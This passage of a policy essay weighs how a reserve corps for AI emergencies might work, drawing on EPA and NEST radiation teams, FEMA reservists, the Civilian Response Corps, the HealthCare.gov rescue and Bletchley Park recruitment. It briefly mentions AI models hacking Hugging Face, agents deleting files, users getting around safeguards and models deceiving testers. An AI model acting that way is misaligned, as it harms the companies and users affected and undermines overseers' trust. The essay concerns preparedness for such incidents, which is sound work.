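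An AI reserve could make similar mistakes with computing power. An agency that set aside computers for testing a dangerous model and then lent them to researchers would need to know how quickly it could get them back.

### A radiation team with too little to do

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has its own radiation response centre in Las Vegas, with about 22 federal employees and a yearly budget of about $5 million. The centre has permanent staff and equipment but handles few incidents. The EPA's regional offices responded to 48 radiation incidents from October 2017 to January 2024, and the centre helped with only five. Just three of the 11 members of its field team had been to a real incident with the centre, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA National Center for Radiation Field Operations' Preparedness* (2025).

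Four of the five cases were routine site assessments, which went well. The fifth was the Woolsey Fire, which burned near a former nuclear research site in California in November 2018. The centre sent a team on 12 November with five air monitors, but three had technical problems and gave unreliable data. The team replaced all five on 18 November, so it took six days to start collecting usable data in an emergency that called for immediate action. Some air samples also arrived at the laboratory without proper paperwork, and staff had to sort out the details in conference calls. The centre never reviewed what had gone wrong.

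It is hard to say how much of this was due to lack of practice. All the centre's staff took part in a large exercise that year, and more exercises would not have helped unless someone had also tested the monitors. But frequent small jobs would probably have revealed the faults earlier, because people would have been using the equipment.

The regional offices had sensible reasons for not calling the centre. They had their own staff and contractors, had to pay for the centre's travel, and wanted their own people to gain experience. AI companies would have much the same reasons for keeping outsiders away from small incidents.

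### Would there be enough AI incidents?

EIS officers and NEST responders stay ready because they have regular cases, someone releases them from other work, and they have the authority and equipment to start. An AI corps could copy much of this, but access would be harder to arrange.

| | EIS | NEST | Possible AI corps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular cases | Ordinary outbreaks | Stray radioactive sources and public events | Minor failures and tests of new models |
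| Time away from other work | Officers serve full-time for two years | Laboratories must support training and missions | Employers would have to agree |
| Access | A state's invitation | Requests from the FBI and local responders | A company's consent or a new law |
| Equipment | The host agency's data and laboratories | Detectors, vehicles and aircraft | Computers, testing tools and prepared accounts |

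Suppose each member of a 100-person AI corps should work on two cases a year, and each case takes a team of eight, as in the Radiological Assistance Program. The corps would need 25 cases a year, or about one every two weeks. A corps of 30 would need only seven or eight. The EPA's regional offices had about that many radiation incidents a year, so the centre's problem was a lack of invitations more than of incidents.

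Minor AI failures are probably common enough to give a small corps enough practice. An AI agent might delete files it shouldn't, or a user might find a new way around a model's safeguards. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face would have made an excellent training case if both companies had given outsiders access. Since companies may refuse, the corps could also help test important new models before release. A model release, like the Super Bowl, is a planned event that gives people a reason to practise together.

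In the earlier example, training 100 reservists for ten days a year used more working days than it saved. Days spent on real cases would offset some of that loss because they also produce useful work, such as a repaired system or a better test, even if no crisis comes.

Small AI cases may be poorer preparation than small radiation cases, though. A detector that finds a medical isotope works the same way on a bomb, but a method that exposes a clumsy deception by one model might fail completely against a more capable one. Members would still learn how to get access, divide up the work and report to whoever is in charge. They could also practise the technical work on systems that researchers had trained to misbehave.

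Congress could guarantee some access by copying a rule from the nuclear order, which requires Energy Department sites with radioactive materials to invite a NEST team to an exercise every three years. The interval for AI companies should be much shorter, perhaps six months, because models change quickly.

### Who could run such a corps

The Institute for Law & AI left open which agency should host a reserve. The nuclear example strengthens the case for the Department of Energy, which already knows how to alert laboratory scientists, release them from their usual work and put them under one commander. AI specialists at the national laboratories would also be less likely than company engineers to be needed in two places at once, since much of their ordinary research could wait during a crisis at an AI company.

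CAISI's daily work is more relevant because it tests AI models. But if it ran the corps alone, its small staff would have to find the cases and train and supervise the members. It might work better if CAISI chose and led the cases and the national laboratories supplied most of the people. The two would need a written agreement, like NEST's, on who takes command and when.

CAISI could start with a small programme modelled on the EIS. If it took ten fellows in January 2027 and gave them a four-week course, they could be helping with cases by February, although their fellowships would run until January 2029. CAISI could hardly supervise many more than ten.

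## Civilian response corps and humanitarian standby rosters

In 2008 the US Congress authorised a reserve of outside experts for countries in or just emerging from war, a step the planned AI reserve had not reached by December 2026. The 2008 reserve was meant to be one of three parts of the State Department's Civilian Response Corps. It was never set up, though the other two parts did send people abroad.

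### A corps in three parts

After the US invasion of Iraq in 2003, an internal State Department report concluded that the government had no permanent civilian staff to plan or run reconstruction. Soldiers had been setting up courts and helping police forces since the interventions of the 1990s. The department opened a coordinating office in 2004 and a small pilot corps in 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *Peacekeeping and Stabilization Missions Abroad* describes the full plan and the department's progress in carrying it out.

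| Part | Members | Notice | Planned size | January 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Government employees assigned to the corps full-time | 48 hours | 250 | 131 |
| Standby | Government employees with other jobs | 30 days | 2,000 | 590 |
| Reserve | Experts from outside the federal government | 45–60 days | 2,000 | 0 |

The active part was a small standing corps. Its members trained for at least eight weeks a year and could spend up to 60% of their time on missions of three to six months, according to the Civilian Response Corps website. The standby part was a roster, and the department used it much less. On 6 January 2012, the corps and its office had 51 people in ten countries, mostly in Afghanistan and Sudan. Of these, 36 were active members (about 27% of the active part), six were standby members (1% of the standby part) and nine were office staff.

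Turnout rates can't be calculated from these figures because nobody recorded how many people the department had asked. But an earlier audit suggests that employers were part of the problem. GAO's *Stabilization and Reconstruction* (2007) found about 90 State Department employees and 210 retirees on the standby list, which had supplied people for only two operations, in Sudan and Chad. The department's inspector general reported that other offices were reluctant to release their staff. Managers didn't want to be left short-handed or lose their best people. These offices all belonged to the same department, so an AI reserve that has to borrow people from private companies would probably meet more resistance.

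Preparation was also inadequate. According to the Civilian Response Corps' *Frequently Asked Questions*, standby members without a security clearance applied for one only when the corps called them up. Many government employees already had clearances, but anyone who didn't would have struggled to deploy within 30 days. Volunteers were supposed to take five courses, but the department's training institute could not have taught the 1,500 people the office planned to recruit in 2009.

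### The reserve that Congress never funded

President George W. Bush said in 2007 that the civilian reserve would work much like the military reserve. Judges, police officers, engineers and city administrators would join for four years, train every year, and serve abroad for up to a year at a time as temporary federal employees.

President Bush's 2008 budget request covered all three parts of the corps, but Congress funded only the first two. President Obama then asked for just over $63 million for the reserve. The appropriations committees of both houses refused because they wanted the department to build the other two parts first. When the administration left the reserve out of its next request, the Senate committee approved of the omission and said it would consider funding the reserve only once the corps had a record of effective operations. This was a reasonable way to protect public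 money, but it made the reserve depend on two programmes that were short of funds.

| Request | Requested for the whole corps and its office | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | $248.6 million | $140 million, in two instalments |
| Fiscal year 2010 | $323.3 million | $150 million, later cut to $80 million |
| Fiscal year 2011 | $184 million | About $40 million |
| Fiscal year 2012 | $92.2 million | About $30 million |

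Congress also had good reasons to doubt the plan. GAO found that the State Department had not defined the reserve's missions, and that the reserve could have deployed to almost any operation in a conflict zone. Without defined missions, nobody could say how many people the reserve needed. The department planned for 2,000, while BearingPoint, a consultancy it had hired, put the minimum at 3,550.

Estimates of the cost varied just as widely. The department expected to spend about $135 million to set up the reserve and keep it ready through 2009, while BearingPoint estimated $341 million for a three-year start-up. The department's figure comes to about $67,000 per member, not counting deployments abroad. More than a third of it was for equipment such as armoured vehicles and body armour, which AI experts would not need. Without the equipment, the cost comes to about $43,500 per member, or $4.4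 million for a reserve of 100. A small reserve would probably cost more per person, since it would still need an office, a recruitment process and a training course. Even $4.4 million is almost half of what CAISI had available to spend in 2025.

Reservists would also have risked losing their jobs, because the bills before Congress in 2007 did not give them the right that military reservists have to return to their old posts. A city engineer could have come home from a year in Sudan to find the post filled, and the city would have lost its engineer for that year. Congress saw the danger of counting the same person as both local staff and a reservist. The law it passed, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires the department to avoid substantially weakening the state and local governments that reservists come from.

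In December 2010 the State Department gave up on the reserve and proposed an "Expert Corps", a standby roster of specialists. The roster would have been cheaper because most of the money would have gone to missions, but its members, like the reservists, would have had no right to return to their old jobs.

A House bill in the current U.S. Congress revives the idea by proposing a Diplomatic Reserve Corps of trained people whom the State Department could call into active service.

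### How the corps shrank

In November 2011 a new State Department bureau took over the corps and soon began to shrink it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *In Brief* (2012), the bureau planned to let the active part fall to 53 members by not replacing people who left. It also closed the corps's warehouse in Virginia and disposed of the vehicles and communications equipment.

One reason was money, since the State Department paid for active members at other agencies. The other was that officials no longer expected to rebuild whole countries after large military interventions. Critics thought this was short-sighted and predicted that soldiers would end up doing civilian work again in the next such war. A reserve for AI emergencies could lose support in the same way after a few quiet years.

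The corps had also struggled to find hosts who wanted it. The State Department's regional bureaus, which normally led the response to a crisis abroad, resisted help from a new office with overlapping duties. The new bureau did little better. The Washington Examiner's *Key John Kerry adviser runs State Department’s redundant, mission-less ‘conflict’ bureau* summarises an inspector general's report which found that most other bureaus were still unsure what the new one was for. The new bureau's staff turnover was 54% between February 2012 and August 2013.

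The corps could be very useful when someone asked for a particular skill. In November 2011, gunfire at an election rally in Liberia killed one person and wounded eight. At the US ambassador's request, the bureau sent an expert in criminal investigations to help a Liberian commission. The investigators found a video of the shooting, and the expert and the Liberians identified three gunmen, including a senior member of the presidential guard and a uniformed policeman. This is probably one of the corps's best stories, since the head of the bureau told it in a speech. But the ambassador already knew which skill was missing, and the job needed only one person.

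### FEMA's on-call reservists

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), by contrast, uses its reservists so much that few may be free to go when a new disaster strikes. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) describes reservists as temporary employees who work intermittently and must be available when needed. In April 2026 FEMA had 6,674 reservists, about 32% of its 20,968 staff, according to GAO.

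FEMA gives each disaster role a title, which employees earn through training, experience and coaching. When managers in the field need someone, a tracking system finds the people with the right title and skills. The agency can therefore ask for a logistics specialist, for example, instead of sending out a general call for help.

However, the system can only find people who are free. GAO reports what share of FEMA's field disaster workforce, including both full-time staff and reservists, was available on several recent dates.

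| Date | Available to deploy |
|---|---|
| Start of the 2024 hurricane season | 17% |
| 1 November 2024 | 4% |
| Start of the 2025 hurricane season | 15% |

The low point came after Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the Southeast less than two weeks apart. FEMA sent out 13,500 employees, the most in its history, and some of them were not fully trained. Most of those unavailable at the start of each season were already working on other disasters, so a low figure doesn't mean that people refused to serve, but it still leaves fewer people for the next disaster. If only 15 of the 100 AI reservists in the earlier example were free when a second crisis began, and 60% of those turned out, nine would come.

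FEMA can move people from old disasters to new ones, but this slows recovery in the places they leave. Frequent staff changes also cause problems. After the 2017 hurricanes, one Puerto Rican town's main contact at FEMA changed at least six times, and officials in three towns said they kept having the same conversations with new people. An AI company that received a different group of reservists every two weeks would spend a lot of time re-explaining its systems.

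### Burnout and job protection

Heavy use also wears people out. GAO reported in 2020 that many FEMA responders had declined deployments in recent disasters because of burnout or harsh conditions in the field. At the start of the 2022 fiscal year, FEMA had about 35% fewer people than it needed. It blamed the shortage partly on the pandemic and the growing number of disasters, which had kept its staff busy all year.

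Since September 2022, FEMA reservists have had the same kind of job protection as military reservists, which Congress extended to them to make it easier to serve. FEMA's *Employment and Reemployment Protections for Reservists* (2024) explains that employers may not punish FEMA reservists or take away their benefits because they leave for a disaster or a critical training course.

The law may have helped, but the evidence is indirect. In October 2023, 13 of FEMA's 23 occupational groups had less than 70% of their target staffing, and by November 2024 only nine did. But FEMA was also recruiting heavily at the time, and these groups include full-time staff who had no other job for the law to protect. Job protection also can't make a reservist available who is exhausted or already working on another disaster.

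The progress did not last. About 4,300 people left FEMA in the 2025 fiscal year, 55% more than the year before. From October 2025 to mid-May 2026, another 2,545 left, while a hiring freeze limited the agency to 134 new employees. FEMA also suspended its staffing targets in 2025 and changed how it collected the data, so its current staffing gaps can't be compared with earlier ones.

FEMA's reservists could not take the government's offers of paid resignation or early retirement, which were mainly for full-time staff, but they depended on people who could. The agency usually had 95 to 100 senior executives, and 58 left in a year. A reserve can keep most of its members and still become much less useful if the people who know how to run a response leave.

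FEMA can also borrow volunteers from other federal agencies, but it expected only about 240 for the 2026 hurricane season, down from 600 in 2025. Those agencies had been cutting their own staff.

### Keeping a roster ready

Rosters are common in international work. Canada, Germany and the United Nations have used them to find civilians to work in countries recovering from war. The Norwegian Refugee Council's roster, NORCAP, lends experts to UN agencies and other organisations. The World Health Organization coordinates a network of institutions that offer their own specialists during disease outbreaks.

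The outbreak network sensibly has each institution decide whether it can spare someone before offering that person's help, whereas the State Department's standby corps recruited volunteers first and then had to persuade their managers. This does not guarantee a large response, since an institution facing the same outbreak may offer nobody, but the organisers find out early when an institution can't help and can ask elsewhere.

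Someone also has to keep the list accurate. The Medical Reserve Corps, a US network of local volunteers, was essential during the COVID-19 pandemic. Yet GAO reported in 2025 that data on the number of volunteers were not always up to date, and that the health department did not always complete its required yearly assessment of what the corps could do. So a volunteer corps can be useful without good records, at least when local organisers know their volunteers, but a national office looking for five people who can examine a stolen model would have more trouble.

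Paying people to manage the roster is worthwhile but isn't enough. In August 2012 the State Department's new bureau had 166 staff, including contractors, and a corps of roughly 600 that was still shrinking. Its managers could not create demand from embassies and regional bureaus that saw no need for the corps. FEMA's managers have had more success because disasters create obvious jobs, most of which the agency has defined in advance.

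Money promised in advance helps most with things that look wasteful in quiet periods. When calls from disaster survivors returned to normal in early 2025, FEMA cut the extra staff for its call centres by about half. In July, floods in Texas killed more than 130 people, and survivors faced long waits and unanswered calls. The cut may have looked reasonable, since FEMA had a large backlog of other work. A fixed budget would have made it harder to cut the staff, but a fixed budget can also pay for the wrong things. For example, Congress set aside $25 million for the Civilian Response Corps's equipment in 2010, and two years later the bureau was getting rid of the corps's vehicles.

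A standby roster with no money for missions can look more capable than it is. The corps's standby members cost the State Department nothing until they deployed, so the department could keep hundreds of names on the roster while sending almost nobody. Organisers of an AI roster should count both the people who have signed up and those who could start work.

Organisers could estimate how many people on a roster would be available by calling everyone twice a year, describing a specific job, and asking whether they could start on Monday and whether their employer would agree. At 15 minutes a call, each round for a roster of 100 would take 25 hours, or about three working days. The estimate would probably be too high, because some people would agree on the phone but decline in a real crisis. Organisers could correct for this by occasionally offering a real job of a week or two and recording who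 came.

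## Brooks's law and the rescue of HealthCare.gov

Even if everyone on a roster comes when called, they may slow the work down at first, because the people already doing it have to stop and teach them. Fred Brooks saw this happen in the 1960s, when he managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. The project fell behind, so he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he generalized from this experience that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule programmers now call Brooks's law.

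Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification". In 2013 a small group of outside engineers helped repair HealthCare.gov, the US government's failing health insurance website, in about six weeks, which seemed to be an exception to the law.

### Why extra people can cause delays

Brooks gave three main reasons why adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, which takes up their time and that of experienced staff. Some work can't be divided, so if a safety test has to run for three weeks, hiring more testers won't finish it sooner. And people who work together have to communicate, which becomes harder as the team grows.

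In a team of n people, each person can talk to n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is n(n−1)/2. Five people form 10 pairs, ten people form 45, and fifty people form 1,225.

Most teams don't need all those conversations. Suppose a manager splits fifty people into ten groups of five, and only the group leaders talk to other groups. Then 10 pairs of people need to talk within each group and 45 among the leaders, or 145 in total. This works only if the groups can do most of their work separately. If a change by one group often breaks something that another group is building, people will have to talk across groups anyway.

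### When newcomers become worth the trouble

Suppose a team takes on five newcomers. Each needs 30 days to become useful and takes up half of a veteran's working day until then. Teaching them takes 5 × 30 × ½ = 75 veteran-days. If each newcomer then does as much as a veteran, whether the team gets more done overall depends on how much time is left.

| Days left when they join | Useful days from newcomers | Veteran-days spent teaching | Net result |
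|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 75 | 75 days lost |
| 45 | 75 | 75 | Break even |
| 60 | 150 | 75 | 75 days gained |

The break-even point is 45 days no matter how many newcomers join, as long as there are enough veterans to teach them. With less time than that, a larger surge does more damage. In practice, newcomers become useful gradually, so the shift from harm to benefit would be less abrupt.

The same calculation lowers the estimate for the 100-person AI reserve in the earlier example. Its 60 reservists supplied 3,000 useful person-days in a 90-day crisis. If each also took up half of a veteran's day for the first 30 days, teaching them would occupy 30 veterans full-time. That would take 900 veteran-days and reduce the net gain to 2,100. CAISI had just over 20 staff in 2025, so it could not have taught all 60 at once even if it had stopped all its other work. Teaching ten at a time would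 occupy only five veterans.

### What studies of programmers found

Computer simulations by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick suggested that adding people to a late project always raises its cost but does not always delay it. The example shows why, since teaching the newcomers always takes 75 days but the team sometimes makes up that time.

Zhou and Mockus measured how many tasks developers completed each month after joining a project. In three small and medium projects, developers' output levelled off within a few months, but in a large project it took up to 12 months. Adjusted for task difficulty, output kept rising throughout the three years of the study. A newcomer can be useful long before reaching full speed, but 30 days may well be optimistic for a large and complicated system.

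Other studies of team size have looked at open-source projects, which publish their code and usually accept changes from outsiders, and their results conflict. *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) measured output by counting commits, or saved changes to the code, in five-day periods. It found that, on average, output rose with the number of active developers to the power of about 4/3, so doubling the developers multiplied output by roughly 2.5.

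Two explanations have been suggested for why commits per developer rise when more developers are active. Developers may prompt one another to contribute, or a larger group may be more likely to include one of the few people who do most of the work. If the second is right, whom a reserve recruits matters more than how many. A busy week before a release could also produce the pattern without either effect, by bringing out more developers and more commits from each of them.

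Scholtes and colleagues (2016), by contrast, found that when a team doubled in size, each active developer made about 15% fewer commits, based on data from 58 projects. Output per person fell most in projects where growth made developers build on more of one another's changes, which supports Brooks's point about communication.

Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, replied that the two studies may contradict each other less than they seem to. Scholtes and colleagues had studied only projects with more than 50 active developers. In the 2014 study, which covered 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors, the advantage of size had also tended to disappear once more than 30 to 50 developers were active at once. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes another study, of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, which found that output grew faster than team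 size but that this effect weakened above ten people.

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) is probably the most careful of these comparisons, although three of its four authors also wrote the 2016 study. The researchers chose 201 projects to cover the full range of team sizes, from 2 people to 1,711. After they adjusted for how many colleagues' code each developer edited and how much of that developer's editing was to other people's code, doubling a team reduced average output per person by 22% to 30%. The doubled team would still produce about 40% to 56% more in total.

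Gote and colleagues also suggest why earlier results differed. Developers who edit the code of more colleagues tend to produce more, and in small teams, each developer edits the code of more colleagues as the team grows. In a study of mostly small projects, the benefit of working with more people could therefore look like a benefit of team size. Above about 50 developers, the number of colleagues whose code each person edits levels off, so large projects seem to divide into smaller circles, much like the ten groups of five.

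None of these studies tests Brooks's law directly, because they compare teams of different sizes and don't look at what happens when people join late. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in output that Gote and colleagues measured. The choice of software for extracting the data can also affect the results. In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated three well-known studies of software development with four different tools, and in one case the overall conclusion changed.

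### How AI assistants could change the sums

Much of this evidence predates capable AI assistants. An assistant can explain unfamiliar code at any hour, which could help newcomers learn faster and ask veterans fewer questions. If it halved the teaching time in the example, the break-even point would fall from 45 days to about 38. If it also cut the ramp-up time from 30 days to 20, the break-even point would be 25 days.

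But veterans use the same assistants. If AI lets a veteran do three times as much work, the project loses three times as much work for each hour the veteran spends teaching. A newcomer may also produce working code with an assistant's help before understanding the system well enough to notice a dangerous mistake, so someone experienced still has to check it. And an assistant can only explain what it has access to, which may not include who can approve a risky change or which alarm everyone has learned to ignore.

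### The surge that failed before the launch

HealthCare.gov opened on 1 October 2013 to let people in 36 states buy insurance under the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, was responsible for the site, and private contractors built most of it.

CMS had already tried a surge about two months before the launch, when it temporarily moved 60 employees from other work to join the 51 already on the project. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017) interviewed 86 people for a case study of the project. Some of those involved thought the surge came too late because there was so much to learn, and they were embarrassed to "add others into a mess". By September, the offices were full of people who had never worked on the project and could not help quickly.

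HealthCare.gov failed almost as soon as it opened. The surge of 60 extra people was probably not the main cause, although the failure looks like an example of Brooks's law. The project had no clear leader, CMS kept changing the requirements, and nobody had tested the whole system from end to end. The extra people could not solve those problems and may have made them worse.

### Who came to the rescue

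A government shutdown began on the day of the launch and kept outside helpers away until 17 October. By then only three in ten visitors could get onto the site, according to Brill's *Obama's Trauma Team* (2014). The president was considering scrapping the site and starting again.

Todd Park, the White House's chief technology officer, recruited the first group. One member, Smith, recalls in *The 10 Year Anniversary of the HealthCare.gov Rescue* (2023) that Park phoned him on 16 October and that he started work two days later. Six people met at the White House that morning, and Mikey Dickerson, who kept large systems running at Google, joined them by phone. Several had worked on Obama's 2012 campaign, so some already knew one another.

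More specialists followed, including Mike Abbott, who had helped stabilise Twitter when it kept crashing. Jeff Zients, a business executive and former budget official, took charge of the repair and reported to the White House. He could add whatever people and equipment he thought necessary.

The engineers offered to work for free, but government rules did not allow volunteers to stay for long. QSSI therefore hired them by the hour, which was quick because the company already had a contract with CMS. Dickerson earned a fraction of his Google salary.

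### What they changed

On the first day, the group drove between government and contractor offices in Washington, Maryland and Virginia, asking what was wrong. The staff mostly couldn't say, because they had no tool that showed how the whole system was performing. Late that evening the group asked to install monitoring software on some of the servers, which meant bypassing the slow official process for changes. A CMS leader in the room agreed, and within moments the group could see the delays and errors.

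The timeline comes mainly from Brill.

| Date in 2013 | Change or event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October | Team installs monitoring | Engineers can see where the site is slow |
| 22 October | Team stores frequently used data where the site can reach it faster | Pages load in two seconds instead of eight |
| 24 October | Dickerson starts meetings twice a day | Engineers choose problems in the morning and report back in the evening |
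| 27–31 October | Equipment at a data centre fails twice | The site is down for most of the period |
| 6–20 November | Team repairs the system that issues identification numbers | A first fix fails, but a second works |
| Late November | Team upgrades hardware and speeds up repairs | The site is ready for far more visitors |
| 1 December | Zients reports the results | The site works 95% of the time, up from 43% a month earlier |

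The team also fixed more than 400 bugs by 1 December and reduced errors from 6% of clicks to 0.5%. The HHS Office of Inspector General gives somewhat different figures for the outages and the site's visitor capacity, but it agrees that CMS met its target. On 23 December, 129,000 people enrolled, about five times as many as in all of October.

Dickerson's meetings had strict rules. People were there to solve problems, not to assign blame, those who knew most about a problem spoke first regardless of rank, and everyone focused on what could go wrong in the next day or two. When an engineer admitted he had probably caused an outage, Dickerson asked everyone there to applaud him.

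The existing contractors did much of the work. Dozens of their engineers fixed faults alongside the newcomers, and managers assigned tasks by skill rather than by employer. QSSI began coordinating all the contractors, which nobody had done properly before. One CMS official said, "CMS didn't need a technological surge, we needed an organizational surge." Terremark supplied more computing power. Brill tells the story largely through the rescuers, while the inspector general gives more credit to CMS and the contractors.

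### Does the rescue refute Brooks's law?

The project was late, and adding people seems to have helped. The team had 44 days from its first morning to 1 December. If it had needed the 30 days of training in the example, it would have roughly broken even. But it installed useful monitoring on the first night and made the site much faster on the fifth day, so it needed little of the usual ramp-up time.

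One reason is that the newcomers had seen the same faults elsewhere. Smith told Brill that he had seen the kind of database problem behind the identification numbers in nearly everything he had worked on. The newcomers didn't need to understand insurance policy to see that a website was repeatedly fetching the same data. Staff who understood the policy sat with them and explained what the site was supposed to do.

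The group was also small at first, and it joined engineers who wanted help. Abbott said he first looked at whether the existing staff would cooperate. If they had refused, he thought writing a new site would have been simpler than working out how theirs operated.

Brooks's other limits still applied. Zients kept asking whether the team would meet the deadline, and Dickerson kept replying that they were already going as fast as they could. As Brill points out, ten programmers can't finish a ten-day repair in one day. When CMS did want many more developers, it gave them separate work, hiring new groups to build replacements for three parts of the site while the main team kept the old parts running.

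A later handover shows how long it takes to learn to run the whole site, which requires much more knowledge than fixing an obvious fault. In January 2014 the consultancy Accenture began to replace CGI Federal, the contractor that had built the core of the site. Although Accenture had worked on several states' insurance sites, its staff shadowed and supported CGI's until the end of February. They took the lead in March, with CGI still helping, and took over fully only after enrolment closed.

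So the rescue fits the exceptions to Brooks's law better than it refutes the law. It is also a single case, and nobody knows how much the contractors would have achieved with better leadership and monitoring but no outsiders. The contractors had started adding staff and computing power before the rescuers arrived.

The rescue also left much undone. In February 2014 the system still could not resolve about 2.6 million cases in which an applicant's details did not match government records, and the automatic payment link to insurers was unfinished. Some staff had worked 24-hour shifts, and some later left CMS or moved to other work to escape the strain.

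In an AI emergency, a similar team would probably be most useful for problems that experienced engineers have seen before, such as overloaded servers, missing monitoring or a badly organised response. If a model deceived its testers in a new way, outsiders could still help organise the investigation, but they would have fewer known fixes to offer.

### From a rescue team to the US Digital Service

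CMS kept some of the rescuers' methods for the next enrolment period. One official told the HHS Office of Inspector General, "We tried to step away from heroics." Managers cut about half of the features staff had asked for, hired a permanent team of engineers to keep the site reliable, and ran practice drills.

In August 2014 the White House created the US Digital Service, with Dickerson as its first head, to make the approach available to other agencies. The service brought in experienced technologists for limited terms and sent small teams to agencies with failing or outdated systems. Unlike reservists, its members had left their old jobs, so no other employer could claim them in an emergency. They also worked on ordinary government projects between crises, which let them practise much as EIS officers do on ordinary outbreaks.

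The US Digital Service depended on the president's support. On 20 January 2025 President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service and made it the base for the Department of Government Efficiency, a campaign to cut federal spending and staff. Layoffs and resignations followed in February, and by the end of the year the government was recruiting new technologists through the US Tech Force.

The Institute for Law & AI warned that a new president might drop a reserve run from the White House. A president could also keep the reserve but give it a different job, as happened with the Digital Service. People who had joined to repair public services then had to decide whether to stay. AI reservists could face the same choice, and those with good jobs elsewhere could easily leave.

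## Code-breakers and scientists recruited in the Second World War

Britain's code-breaking agency had about 200 staff when the Second World War began in September 1939 and nearly 9,000 at the end of 1944. Its head had prepared a list of academics before the war, which gave the agency a small group of very able people at the start. It could absorb thousands more because managers divided the work into jobs most newcomers could learn in a few weeks.

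The agency was called the Government Code and Cypher School (GC&CS). Its wartime headquarters was Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London.

### Denniston's emergency list

Alastair Denniston, who ran GC&CS, had broken codes for the Admiralty during the First World War. Some of his old colleagues had since returned to universities, where they could look out for recruits. *'Bright chaps for hush-hush jobs'* (Smith, 2018) describes letters that Denniston wrote to an Oxford official in 1932 and 1935. He sent the later one because he might need people who knew Italian if relations with Italy got worse. By 1938 the agency was also running short courses in codes and ciphers for promising academics.

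Denniston did much of his recruiting over dinner at Oxford and Cambridge colleges. His colleague Josh Cooper, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Gordon Welchman*, thought the training course had been enormously important, partly because Denniston invited mathematicians as well as language scholars like those he already employed. The mathematicians were especially keen to work on Enigma, the German armed forces' cipher machine.

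Nigel de Grey, a senior manager at Bletchley, wrote in a 1949 review that the agency had earmarked about 60 suitable men and that all of them had joined by the time war broke out (Grey and Sturdy, 2006, *Historicising knowledge-intensive organizations*). That would be a turnout of 100%, compared with the 60% assumed for the AI reserve in the earlier example. De Grey may have overstated this slightly, since Dennis Babbage, a Cambridge mathematician who attended the pre-war training, did not reach Bletchley until January 1940 (Churchill College, Cambridge, 2022). But turnout was clearly very high, presumably because a declared war gave the men good reason to come and their colleges good reason to release them.

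Personal contacts helped Denniston find people quickly and judge whether he could trust them, but relying on them meant he overlooked many others. He rarely looked beyond Oxford and Cambridge, mostly avoided female candidates, and was reluctant to tell London University about secret vacancies. In 1937 the agency turned down a man of 33 as too old. Derek Taunt, who arrived in 1941, thought he might have come in time for the early breakthroughs if he had gone to a different school or college. A trusted background also didn't guarantee loyalty. John Cairncross, a Cambridge graduate who worked at Bletchley, was a Soviet spy.

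GC&CS had to compete with the armed forces for people it already employed. Conscription temporarily removed Gordon Welchman, the mathematician who ran one of the main Enigma sections. There had been many similar cases, but his case led the authorities to let GC&CS exempt any man it declared essential, as long as it did not abuse the power.

### The US Navy's correspondence course

Laurance Safford, who led the US Navy's code-breakers, used correspondence courses to train and select some of his reserve officers. His first course had 12 lessons, and students promised not to consult any textbook. Frank Raven, who took the course, described it in an interview for the NSA (1972). Safford included work he knew to be impossible and might let students struggle for a long time before admitting this. He dropped anyone who did not finish, and hoped one student in a hundred would be the kind he wanted.

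An undated version of the Navy's elementary course, which the mathematician Christensen has put online, begins with the mechanics of English and with ciphers that replace one letter with another. The course taught students general methods, but they would still have had to learn about particular foreign machines once on duty.

From 1935 the Navy also brought selected reserve officers to Washington for advanced training, normally for two weeks. Safford (1952), in *A Brief History of Communications Intelligence in the United States*, recalls that a declaration of national emergency in 1941 allowed the Navy to call up the reservists it had earmarked.

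Raven was recruited earlier, in 1940, when Safford wrote that he would have authority to call him up the following week and asked whether he would rather volunteer. Raven reported for duty that autumn. He had been studying naval German, but the Navy assigned him to Japanese diplomatic messages. His boss sent him into a room with a copy of the Japanese cipher machine and told him not to come out until he understood it, which took two and a half days. His years of doing puzzles had probably prepared him for this better than his German had.

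Reserve officers can explain only a small part of the growth in the Navy's code-breaking organisation. It had 147 people in June 1940, not counting 150 direction-finding operators, and 730 in December 1941, of whom only 75 were officers. The Navy also lacked translators, which Safford considered the main limit on what it could learn from one important Japanese code, so more code-breakers would have helped little without more people to translate their work.

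Safford had written a secret plan for what his staff should do in a war. By Raven's account, he could not find it the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, made his staff empty their desks in front of him, and never found it. Raven told this story three decades later and obviously enjoyed it, so he may have embellished some details, but it is still a good reason to keep a second copy of such a plan.

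### Did the national registers do better?

Departments in both countries also used registers to find and place specialists more systematically. Britain's Ministry of Labour compiled a Central Register of people with scientific, technical and professional qualifications, and the US government set up a National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel in 1940. The American roster's staff sent out questionnaires and put the answers on punched cards, so that officials could search for an unusual combination of skills. But officials could not tell from a card whether someone was exceptionally good or could keep a secret.

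Personal contacts did more than official channels to find Bletchley's early code-breakers, bringing in the original 60 and many others. Contacts produced fewer recruits as more of the likely candidates joined the armed forces, and de Grey complained that informal recruiting clashed with the official system. The agency then searched other universities, the forces and the civil service. Officials could compel well-qualified people to attend an interview, and had instructions to put them forward even if they did not want the job. Official channels supplied most of the thousands who followed the early recruits.

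### How soon the recruits were useful

Polish code-breakers gave the British recruits a large head start. Enigma scrambled letters with a set of rotating wheels. To read its messages, an outsider needed to know the wiring inside the wheels, which rarely changed, and the settings, which changed every day.

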